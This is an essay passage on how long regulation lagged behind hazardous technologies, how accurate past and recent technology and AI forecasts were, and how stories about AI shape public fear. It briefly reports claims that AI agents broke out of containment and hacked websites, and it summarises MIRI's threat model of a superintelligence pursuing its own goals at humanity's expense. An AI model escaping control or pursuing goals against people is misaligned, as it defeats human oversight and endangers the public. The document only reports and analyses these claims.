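The dial painters got the least help, although their remedy was the cheapest. Their illness was slow and scattered, so it never became a focusing event, the kind of sudden disaster that the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied in *After Disaster* by comparing earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. According to Mowl's summary for a university course, Birkland found that a disaster shifts power among groups that were already looking for an opportunity. Congress had argued about oil spill liability for more than a decade before the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, and it passed a law the next year.

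The *Moselle* and the poisonous elixir fit this account, because in both cases a bill was already before Congress. The Memphis explosion of 1830 led to research instead of a law, and at the time nobody could say what the law should require. Byers died before the stronger drug bill existed. But a waiting bill is only a partial explanation, because legislators always have many bills waiting and it is easy to pick out the relevant one after a disaster.

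A quick law also isn't necessarily a good one. *Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) begins with the common observation that crises lead to new regulation, but their book, *Policy Shock*, describes responses ranging from cosmetic measures that hide inaction to stricter standards and reorganised agencies. The steamboat law of 1838 was close to the cosmetic end. Congress chose weaker rules than those in the Franklin Institute's draft, which had been available for two years.

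### Comparing the delays

The next table gives the regulatory lag for each hazard and the reason for each starting date.

| Hazard | Remedy available, and why that date | Remedy required | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers, US | 1836, Franklin Institute report | 1852 law | 16 years |
| Factory boilers, Massachusetts | 1852, start of federal tests on steamboats | 1907 law | 55 years |
| Railway block signalling, Britain | 1869, Board of Trade circular | 1889 Act | 20 years |
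| Railway continuous brakes, Britain | 1877, Board of Trade circular | 1889 Act | 12 years |
| Freight car couplers, US | 1887, industry agreed on a standard type | 1893 Act | 6 years |
| Overhead wires, New York | After 1884, since the city had no workable conduits yet | 1884 law | None, but enforcement took years |
| Unlicensed pilots and aircraft, US | 1919, Paris Convention | 1926 Act | 7 years |
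| Radium tonics, US | 1925, Martland's proof of harm, since sellers could simply stop | 1938 Act | 13 years |
| Private power reactors, US | By 1951, written hazard reports for each design | 1954 Act, before any private plant ran | None |
| Recombinant DNA, US | February 1975, safeguards agreed at Asilomar | June 1976 guidelines, for NIH-funded work | About 1 year |

Other dates are defensible. The steamboat lag shrinks to two years if the weak law of 1838 counts as regulation, and grows to 29 if the French rules of 1823 count as the remedy. The lags also exclude any time companies were given to comply after a law passed.

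Regulation did not take longer to come for technologies whose promoters promised more. Promoters of atomic power promised more than almost anyone, yet officials reviewed reactor designs from the start, while regulation took longest to reach factory boilers. The period could partly explain this, since governments had far more inspectors and scientists in 1954 than in 1838. The reactor row also leaves out later failures, such as the postponed tests of emergency cooling.

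Officials' power to stop work before it began is a better predictor of when regulation came than hype is. The Atomic Energy Commission could refuse a licence, the NIH could refuse a grant, and the Board of Trade could hold up a new railway line. Hype could still lengthen a delay indirectly by drawing in money for construction before officials had rules to enforce, as the railway boom may have done. On this evidence, less hype would probably have changed how much people built and bought more than when laws were passed.

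### The technologies people remember

Ten rows are too few for statistics, and they are not a random sample. Historians write about technologies that became important and hazards that killed people. They have less to write about when a rule arrived in time and nobody was hurt. The table therefore probably makes regulation look slower than it usually is.

A list of late laws also leaves out rules that came too early or did harm. From 1865, British law required someone to walk ahead of a steam vehicle on the road, at first carrying a red flag. Lindsey (2026) classes these Red Flag Acts as regulation that caused unintended harm. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) goes further and argues that law should not chase technology, however fast it moves. The list can't refute that argument, because it contains no cases where waiting turned out well.

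Survival also skews the record in the other direction. A technology has to be reasonably safe, or become so, before everyone uses it. People who dismiss warnings about AI sometimes point to technologies that earlier generations feared and everyone now uses safely, but their examples rarely include radium tonics or hydrogen-filled passenger airships, which never became safe enough. Others, such as steamboats and airliners, became safe partly because frightened people demanded rules.

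The choice of comparison can also determine the conclusion. RAND compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and observed that people already use such analogies to justify the rules they propose. A fairer test would start with a list made before anyone knew the outcomes, such as the machines shown at the 1893 Chicago fair. Researchers could then follow every item, including those that failed, killed nobody or never needed a law.

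## Does excitement make forecasts too high?

Old forecasts are close to the list a fair test needs, because people wrote them down before anyone knew which technologies would succeed. Researchers who graded them found that most failed. But excitement was only one of the reasons, and many recent forecasts about AI were much too low.

### Grading old predictions

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions Americans made in those years with what later happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. General technical expertise helped slightly at best, and experts predicting in their own field did no better than other people. Predictions that things would stay the same were right about as often as predictions of change, so being less excited gave forecasters little advantage.

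In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by 2000. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts grade the forecasts from 1 (a truly remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). About 45 per cent passed, with an average grade of 2 or better. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that the best grades went to forecasts such as cheap worldwide communication and business computers, and the worst to human hibernation, missile defence and the use of nuclear explosives for jobs such as mining.

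Kahn and Wiener were hopeful about all the fields they covered, but about 80 per cent of their forecasts on computers and communication came true, compared with fewer than half in other fields. Their enthusiasm alone can't explain this difference.

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, checked 435 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. It generally counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast period before or after the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000, for example, succeeded if the event happened from 1997 to 2003. By this rule, 35 per cent succeeded, including 12 of the 32 checked from Kahn and Wiener's book.

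Forecasts that extended numerical trends succeeded 48 per cent of the time, while those based on expert opinion succeeded 16 per cent of the time. All the expert forecasts came from one 1964 report, though, so their lower success rate may reflect that report more than expert opinion in general.

Low success rates don't show that forecasters were too hopeful, since they could also have been too cautious. Mullins found that forecast dates were too early about as often as too late. So did Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. But nobody can calculate an error in years for a predicted event that has never happened, such as human hibernation, and leaving out those failures makes forecasters look less over-hopeful than they were. On the other hand, a list of predicted inventions omits those that nobody thought of, which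 hides cases where people expected too little.

The graders also had to leave out many forecasts they could not check. Mullins could verify 435 of 761. In a larger review by the same firm, analysts verified 1,055 of 2,092, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

### A machine can work and still not sell

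A prediction about a technology can be wrong about what it will do, how fast people will adopt it, what it will cost or how it will change society. These errors are largely independent. By 1945 engineers could build a good small aeroplane, but forecasters who expected millions of families to buy one were badly wrong about adoption. Errors can also cancel out. British traffic takers in the 1830s misjudged both railway fares and passenger numbers, but the two errors offset each other and their revenue predictions were good.

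Wise found that predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Similarly, in Mullins's figures, 37 per cent of technology forecasts succeeded, compared with 18 per cent of economic forecasts. However, most of the economic forecasts used imagined scenarios, a method with a poor record on other subjects too, so the economy may be a little easier to predict than these figures suggest.

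### The reactors that nobody built

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission forecast that the country would have about 1,200 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, where one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large reactor. The country actually had about 98 gigawatts that year, so the forecast was around twelve times too high. The table helps show where the error came from.

| Capacity | Gigawatts |
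|---|---|
| Nuclear capacity forecast for 2000 | 1,200 |
| All American power stations in 2000, of every kind | About 810 |
| Nuclear capacity if utilities had finished the 200 or so reactors they ordered after the turnkey plants | Roughly 200 |
| Actual nuclear capacity in 2000 | About 98 |

If every American power station in 2000 had been nuclear, the forecast would still have been almost 50 per cent too high. So the forecasters overestimated the demand for electricity as well as the appeal of reactors. Americans' use of electricity had been doubling about every ten years. At that rate, it would have grown about sevenfold over the 28 years from 1972 to 2000, but it only slightly more than doubled. Rising construction costs also made reactors a poor way to meet the demand that did appear.

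The Commission's forecasts were more cautious before utilities rushed to order reactors. In 1962, it expected 40 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 1980, and the country ended up with about 52. By 1967, in the middle of the rush, it had raised its 1980 forecast to about 150, nearly three times the actual figure. The timing fits the idea that excitement inflated the forecasts, but officials could also point to real orders from companies spending their own money.

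The Commission also stood to gain from a high forecast because it wanted money for breeder reactors, which would be most useful if hundreds of ordinary reactors were about to use up the cheap uranium. But utilities expected similar growth in demand when they planned coal plants, so atomic hype explains at most part of the high forecast. The 1972 forecast probably misled planners more than the vague hope of power "too cheap to meter" did, because it gave them a number and a date they could use.

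### H. G. Wells and the aeroplane

Enthusiasts can also expect too little. In *Anticipations* (1901), the novelist H. G. Wells made dozens of predictions about the new century. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* reports a later assessment that about 80 per cent were at least partly right. Yet Wells wrote that a successful aeroplane would fly and land safely long before 2000, "and very probably before 1950", and the Wright brothers flew two years after the book appeared.

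The prediction was literally correct, because 1903 is before 1950, but it was far too slow for anyone planning an army or a railway. In the same book, Wells could not imagine a submarine doing anything except "suffocate its crew and founder at sea". In September 1914, one German submarine sank three British cruisers in a morning.

Famous mistakes like these don't show which kind is more common. A commenter in *Futurism’s Track Record*, an online discussion, warns that people who pick old predictions unsystematically may end up with ones that were either right or spectacularly wrong.

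### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

The writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts about AI with the 18 months of progress that followed, and concluded in October 2026 that most people had expected too little (*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). The public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Things they said would happen in six months typically took between six and eighteen.

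| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
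| Longest tasks, measured by how long they take people, that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd predicted faster progress than most people on both tests, but his forecasts were still far too low. In *AI 2027*, a scenario many readers considered extreme, the largest AI company was earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic's actual rate was about $65 billion. Overall, however, events have moved about 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in the scenario.

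Forecasters in another survey also tended to expect too little progress, but by much less than Todd's examples suggest. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the best result was 40.7. They expected 60 per cent on a test of simple computer tasks, where AI reached 72.6, and their forecast for Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, was 20 points too low. Todd's comparison also covers a short period of unusually rapid progress, and forecasters who underestimated progress in that period could overestimate it in the next.

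AI advanced in mathematics faster than almost everyone expected. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, the median estimate was that AI would not solve an important open problem, such as one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had put the chance of AI solving a problem of this kind by the end of 2027 at only 7 per cent.

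### Did distrust of hype make forecasts too low?

Some people who expected rapid progress were told they had fallen for marketing. In March 2025 Todd published an essay arguing that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, and many readers said it repeated company leaders' hype. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict the breakthrough in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

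In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago, sceptical colleagues would have said that a dangerous AI would give plenty of warning, and that the time to panic would be when AI agents broke out of containment, hacked websites together or solved Millennium Prize problems. He writes that these things have now happened, and complains that some sceptics respond to each one by naming a new event that would change their minds.

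Aaronson's complaint is fair when aimed at people who named a test and then ignored the result, but it does not show that distrust caused the low forecasts. The researchers who answered the 2024 survey had built careers on AI, yet they expected its advances in mathematics decades later than those advances actually came.

Todd's own mistakes had simpler explanations. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misread how test scores rise. If each step of progress doubles a score, going from 2 to 4 per cent looks trivial but is as much progress as going from 10 to 20. Someone who expects the score to rise by the same number of points each year will forecast too low, whatever they think of AI companies.

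To find out how much distrust mattered, researchers would need to ask forecasters beforehand how much they trusted AI companies, then check whether the least trusting forecasters made the predictions that fell furthest below the results. Discounting a company leader's claim is reasonable. A prediction of rapid progress is very weak evidence if the leader would make it whether or not progress was coming, and a forecaster should then rely on other evidence. Distrust becomes a bias when it pushes the forecast below what that other evidence supports.

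### What people now disagree about

In early 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel starts from mathematics, where AI progressed fastest on problems whose answers a computer or an expert can check. Patel thinks much of AI research is similar. A laboratory can measure whether a new method trains a model more cheaply or makes it better at predicting text it has not seen, without needing an elegant theory of why the method works. AI that is good at such problems could therefore improve AI itself, and the better AI could then learn the skills that current models lack. Patel also cites an assessment by the evaluation group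 METR, which found that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from using AI in research.

One critic answered that choosing what to measure is the hard part, because AI can raise a score without becoming more capable. Patel replied in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that researchers already have many hard measures of progress, such as how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen, and that general improvements in AI show up on many of them. Patel added that better training data had come mostly from filtering text and generating more of it, which AI researchers already do without expertise in other subjects.

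In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a chance of around 20 per cent that a rapid cycle of self-improvement would make AI better than every human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, put the same chance above 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

They disagree mainly about whether AI could keep making itself much better without a matching increase in computer chips and real-world data. Erdil thinks the evidence that it could is too weak to justify high confidence. But Erdil does not seem to consider AI empty hype, and expects that by the end of 2027 it will beat any video game sold on the large online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

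The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI is improving quickly but expect society to change more slowly. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, distinguishes between inventing new AI methods, developing useful products, and adopting them. Each stage takes time, so they expect the largest economic effects to take decades. By "normal" they meant comparable to electricity or the internet, and they had to explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that they did not mean mundane.

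Their recent statements leave more room for a sudden change. In July, Narayanan told a machine-learning conference that the framework holds unless something like self-improving AI breaks the pattern (*What will be left for us to work on?*, 2026). In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research group that will study self-improvement and the obstacles to adoption (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). They report that expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by advanced AI agents, and they see a growing gap between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones.

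The disagreement has narrowed to how much of AI research can be checked. If most of it can, Patel's forecast becomes much more plausible, and the rejected papers may reflect a temporary weakness. If AI research depends on open-ended judgement, progress in mathematics is a poor guide to progress in AI research.

### Profit, jobs and safety

Someone who correctly forecasts what AI can do could still be wrong about its financial results. Revenue has grown faster than superforecasters expected, but profit also depends on what companies spend to earn it. A forecaster can also underestimate the technology and still overestimate revenue. Todd's forecasts for mathematics and programming were far too low, but Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies' revenue rate at the end of 2026 may prove too high.

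Most forecasters also expected AI to have little effect on total output and employment by now, and they were right. In Patel's example, a model can solve a Millennium Prize problem but still can't replace his video editor, because a job involves learning many things that nobody has turned into a test. Kapoor and colleagues consider medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), from the newsletter How to Think About Technology, says people are adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable". These observations support the slow-adoption view so far, but they can't rule out the sudden change that Narayanan treats as an exception.

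Forecasts of safety need yet another kind of evidence. A more capable system could do more damage, but people also need to know whether it will follow instructions and whether anyone would notice if it did not. Erdil and Kokotajlo agree on much about future capabilities but disagree about how well powerful AI would treat people.

A good safety forecast can also look wrong because people listened to it. John Vanston, chairman of the consultancy Technology Futures, points out that decision-makers often act to prevent what the best forecasts predict. Because biologists paused their DNA experiments in 1974, it is hard to tell whether they overestimated the danger or prevented it.

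### What keeping score can correct

A scoring rule turns a forecast and its outcome into a number. A common one, the Brier score, works like this:

score = (probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. Someone who gives an event a 90 per cent chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 every time.

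Kahn and Wiener's list shows how this scoring penalises overconfidence. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates behind the list. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected about that share of the innovations to come true, partly because the book's shorter list of "less likely" innovations includes some with odds as high as five to one in favour, and everything on the main list should have been more likely than that. If they gave each innovation a 90 per cent chance and 45 per cent came true, their average score was (0.45 × 0.01) + (0.55 × 0.81), or about 0.45. Giving every innovation a 50 per cent chance would have earned a better score of 0.25.

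The rule also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Suppose a promoter thinks a product has a 20 per cent chance of working by next year. Saying 20 per cent gives an expected score of 0.16, while saying 90 per cent gives a worse one of 0.65. The expected score is always lowest when the stated probability matches the forecaster's belief, so a sceptic who understates the chance also gets a worse expected score.

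One event is weak evidence of who forecasts well. If AI has not surpassed human experts by 2029, Erdil's forecast of 20 per cent will score 0.04, better than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50 per cent. If it has, Erdil's forecast will score 0.64 and the other will still score 0.25. Either result could come from luck, so a fair comparison needs many questions with clear dates and wording. Even trained graders struggle with vague forecasts. Mullins's team needed at least moderate interpretation for 41 per cent of the forecasts it checked.

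Each year, the State of AI Report makes about ten predictions, which its own team grades in the next edition. Of the 69 made from 2018 to 2025, the team graded 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. The 48 per cent success rate is hard to judge without knowing how difficult the predictions were. Muehlhauser makes the same point about Kahn and Wiener's forecasts, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely each innovation seemed.

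A company leader who gains more from investors' excitement than from a reputation for accuracy will keep overpromising despite a bad score. But other people can use the score to work out how much to discount the next promise, as Todd did by stretching "six months" to as much as eighteen. The published records are most useful for questions that are easy to grade, such as test scores and revenue. They are much less useful for forecasts of serious accidents, because a forecaster may have only a few cases to learn from, and each one may change what people do next.

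## How do stories about AI affect what the public fears?

Most people hear loose stories about where AI is heading and whom it will help or hurt, and few read forecasts with dates and probabilities. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52 per cent of Americans felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, while only 9 per cent felt more excited than concerned. The stories may have contributed to that concern, but so may people's own experience of using AI and watching it change their work.

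### Four stories

Company leaders often promise abundance. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in his essay *The Gentle Singularity* that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. The investor Marc Andreessen had gone further in a 2023 manifesto, declaring that more technology could solve any material problem. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) points out that Andreessen treats regulation and pessimism as the enemies of this future.

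In its 2025 statement *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit group, argues that an AI more intelligent than people would pursue its own goals and could wipe out humanity as a side effect. The institute wants governments to agree on a way to halt AI development. According to *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, a journalist's newsletter, many people with such fears would rather be called advocates of AI safety than doomsayers.

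Governments often describe AI as a race between nations. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 begins by saying that the United States is racing for global dominance in AI, and compares this to the space race. American officials spoke similarly of a "nuclear power race" in 1953.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* treats AI as an ordinary tool, like electricity. This story gets less attention than more dramatic ones. *WHO and artificial intelligence*, a study of health policy, distinguishes "strong" narratives about superintelligence, extinction or sweeping change from "weak" ones about particular uses of AI, and finds that public debate mostly repeats the strong ones.

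The same person can tell several of these stories. Altman also signed a May 2023 statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that stories about AI tend to make its future look fixed, which narrows the choices that governments consider. They compared Andreessen's manifesto and *The Problem* with a text by the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies present harms such as surveillance and bias. But they report that the institute thinks communities can reshape or refuse AI, so its view doesn't fit the pattern. They also read only one text from each camp, and these texts are evidence of what the writers believed, not of what the public came to fear.

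### Magical and accurate

Some talk about AI combines wonder with claims of scientific precision. In *Enchanted Determinism*, Campolo and Crawford (2020) studied how people described deep learning, a method in which a computer finds patterns in large amounts of data instead of following rules that people wrote. Engineers could measure how often such a system was right, but often could not explain why. Campolo and Crawford use the term "enchanted determinism" for talk that presents these systems as magical, because nobody fully understands them, yet able to detect people's identities, emotions and character with great accuracy.

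One of Campolo and Crawford's examples is AlphaGo, a program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016. A reporter called one of its moves beautiful and wrote that no human would have made it. They reply that the program was only doing mathematical optimisation on a huge scale. But they also write that it analysed every possible move, which is not quite right. Go has far too many possible continuations, so AlphaGo used neural networks to pick out the ones worth examining.

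Campolo and Crawford's more worrying example is a 2018 study in which a program guessed sexual orientation from photographs on a dating website. The program was right for 81 per cent of men and 71 per cent of women, while human judges were right for 61 and 54 per cent. Campolo and Crawford object that these figures drew attention away from whether anyone should build such a program, and from how little its designers could explain.

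The figures also sound more impressive than they are. Suppose that 50 men in a sample of 1,000 are gay and the other 950 are straight, and that the program is right about 81 per cent of each group. It would label about 41 gay men and 181 straight men as gay, so more than four-fifths of the men it labelled as gay would be straight.

Campolo and Crawford conclude that enchantment protects the makers of AI from accountability. They studied language, so they show how a company could use mystery as an excuse, but not whether courts or officials accept it. Mystery can also make people more cautious. When the computer scientist Stuart Russell called deep learning "a kind of magic", he was admitting that researchers did not understand why it worked. Nuclear power was frightening partly because it, too, seemed poorly understood.

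### When warnings repeat the advertising

The technology scholar Lee Vinsel coined the term "criti-hype" for warnings that repeat a technology's hype, as some critics of the railway mania did. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI that cannot do what its sellers claim, applies the idea to software that supposedly reads emotions from faces. A critic who warns that the software will let governments manipulate whole populations accepts that it works. A ban based on that warning might leave employers free to use the software on job applicants, and would support the manufacturers' claims. Pointing out that the software misjudges people avoids supporting those claims.

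Vinsel has also complained that researchers who care about harm often study fashionable new inventions before many people use them. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises his argument for more research on technologies that are already hurting people.

Other critics make the stronger charge that AI companies spread fear on purpose. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares them with the cigarette makers who met in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence against smoking by calling for more research. In Kayser-Bril's view, AI companies instead overwhelm the debate with possible future dangers. The linguist Emily Bender told the BBC that the companies' warnings belong to a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*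 (2026). Bender thinks the warnings distract from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers.

Companies gain something when people believe their product is powerful enough to be dangerous. But *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation for why warnings and investment grew together. ChatGPT impressed investors and also worried people who thought about where such systems might lead, so neither reaction had to cause the other. The charge that warnings are marketing also fits some speakers much better than others. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants to stop the companies' main work, so it is unlikely to be trying to help them sell it.

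The idea of criti-hype, or criticism that repeats hype, is useful only where the original claim is inflated. Emotion-reading software, for example, can't do what its sellers claim. But claims about AI's ability in mathematics, which looked inflated to many people in 2025, had largely come true by late 2026, so a warning that took them seriously was not repeating hype. Critics therefore have to check what a system can do before they dismiss a warning about it.

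### Who finds AI magical?

Most laboratory experiments on awe have used natural scenery, but Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) asked people about AI itself. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, they report that people who understand AI less tend to be keener to use it. Most people they polled expected the opposite, and all 36 executives they surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at knowledgeable customers.

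Tully and colleagues measured knowledge of AI with two multiple-choice tests. One had 25 questions on where companies use AI, how it works, good practice and regulation. The other had 17 questions, one for each skill on a published list. Two chatbots wrote sets of possible questions for this test, and the researchers chose from them. The table shows how participants' other answers changed with each additional test question they got right.

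| Study | Participants | What they rated | Change per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 countries | Agreement with four statements about AI products | No test; agreement was lower where AI expertise was higher |
| 2 | 234 undergraduates | Using a chatbot for four writing assignments, from 1 to 5 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 401 online workers | Use of five kinds of AI tool in the past six months, from 1 to 5 | −0.09 |
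| 4 | 1,006 people representative of the US | Preference for AI over a person in five tasks, from 1 to 7 | −0.10 |
| 5 | 1,000 online volunteers | The four statements from Study 1, from 1 to 7 | −0.04 |
| 6 | 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a person in 26 tasks, from 1 to 7 | −0.05 |
| 7 | 1,006 members of a consumer panel | Preference for AI over a person in ten tasks, from 1 to 7 | −0.12 for distinctly human tasks, +0.08 for others |

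In Study 4, someone with ten more correct answers would typically rate AI about one point lower on the seven-point scale. The difference in Study 5 was much smaller.

The country comparison used an Ipsos survey of online adults from late 2021, before ChatGPT. For each country, Tully and colleagues averaged the shares of people who agreed with each of the four statements, one of which was that AI products make life easier. They compared this average with an index of AI talent based on job titles, programming activity and coursework. Their result implies that agreement would be about 6 percentage points lower in a country with twice another's talent score. The gap shrinks to under 4 points after adjusting for income, education and life expectancy.

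This is weaker evidence than the individual tests. The index measures a country's specialists, who may have little effect on what everyone else knows. One of the four statements was that AI will profoundly change the respondent's life within five years, and people could agree because they dread the change.

Tully and colleagues think that people who know less about AI like it more because they find it magical. In Study 4, people who scored lower on AI knowledge were more likely to agree with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry". Using mediation analysis, the researchers estimated that seeing AI as magical accounted for roughly a tenth to a third of the link between low knowledge and a preference for AI, so most of the link had some other source. In Study 5 they also measured awe, with statements such as "I have goosebumps and gasp". The results were consistent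 with low knowledge leading people to see AI as magical, which leads to awe and then to interest in AI products.

Mediation analysis cannot establish the direction of cause, because people who already like AI may be more likely to call it magical. Study 7 instead tested the explanation by randomly assigning people to judge either tasks that seem to need distinctly human qualities, such as writing an opinion column, or related tasks that don't, such as checking a news story's sources. People who knew less about AI were again keener to use it for the human tasks, but people who knew more were keener to use it for the other tasks. This suggests that less knowledgeable people are not simply enthusiastic about every use of AI.

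Careless answering could explain part of these results. People who click at random get low test scores and give middling ratings. Those ratings look enthusiastic about AI if attentive people mostly prefer a human, and reluctant if attentive people mostly prefer AI. Tully and colleagues used attention checks, and the student result held after they removed the 42 per cent who had failed one, so carelessness is unlikely to explain everything. However, no study tested whether teaching people about AI lowers their interest in it.

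### More awe and more fear

In Study 5, people who gave fewer correct answers also tended to be both more receptive to AI and more afraid of it. Based on the study's figures, someone with five fewer correct answers out of 17 than another person would typically score about 0.7 points higher on awe, 0.2 points higher on interest in AI products, and 0.45 points higher on fear that AI will turn against humans, make them obsolete or cost them their humanity. That person would also rate AI about 0.35 points less capable. All four scales ran from 1 to 7.

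This finding fits poorly with the affect heuristic, the tendency to think that what we like is also safe. But the questions were about different things, and a person can fear that AI will make humanity obsolete and still use it to find recipes. The study also compared people with different test scores, so it does not show whether awe itself raises or lowers fear.

Campolo and Crawford described talk that makes AI seem both magical and extremely accurate, but people who knew less about AI found it more magical and thought it less capable. So the public's wonder at AI may be quite different from experts' praise of it.

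Stone's press release for the study, *Viewing AI as Magical Sparks Adoption Among Less Tech-Savvy Consumers*, quotes Longoni as saying that people familiar with AI focus on "its technical limitations and ethical challenges". The study's data do not fully support this explanation, since people who knew more about AI rated it as more ethical and, in Study 5, as more capable.

The study recommends "promoting an aura of magic" to customers who know little about AI, while warning companies not to exploit them. This advice is uncomfortable because those customers are also the most afraid of AI and where it is leading.

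### Do extinction stories distract people?

Critics such as Bender worry that talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first and third used American volunteers, and the second used equal numbers from Britain and the United States.

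Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI threatening humanity's existence. Others read about AI's present problems, such as bias and misinformation, or about its benefits, and a comparison group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results. The table gives the average difference between people who read the extinction headlines and people who read none.

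| What people rated | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000) | Study 3 (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm, from 1 to 5 | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm, from 1 to 5 | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, from 1 to 10 | not asked | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm, from 1 to 10 | not asked | −0.42* | +0.11* |

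An asterisk marks a difference that was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and even if none were true, three or four would be expected to pass the usual threshold by chance.

The headlines made people think AI was somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe, but they did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. The main exception was in Study 2, where people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger third study did not reproduce it, but its results are still consistent with a drop in concern of up to about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale, so a small distraction effect remains possible.

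Participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested campaign messages on 1,063 people, similarly argues that warnings of extinction have failed to produce lasting public action, while concern rises when people hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. Part of its explanation is that people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to imagine very rapid growth.

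The experiments give some support to Vinsel, since warnings made AI seem more powerful. But thinking that AI could cause a disaster is different from wanting to buy it or invest in it.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an online commentary, took the results as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. A few headlines cannot reproduce years of coverage, and the short videos in the awe experiments had the same limitation. Participants could also raise their rating of one danger without having to lower the other, whereas a newspaper has limited space and a foundation has limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, accepts that the experiments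 count against distraction in individuals but notes that they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

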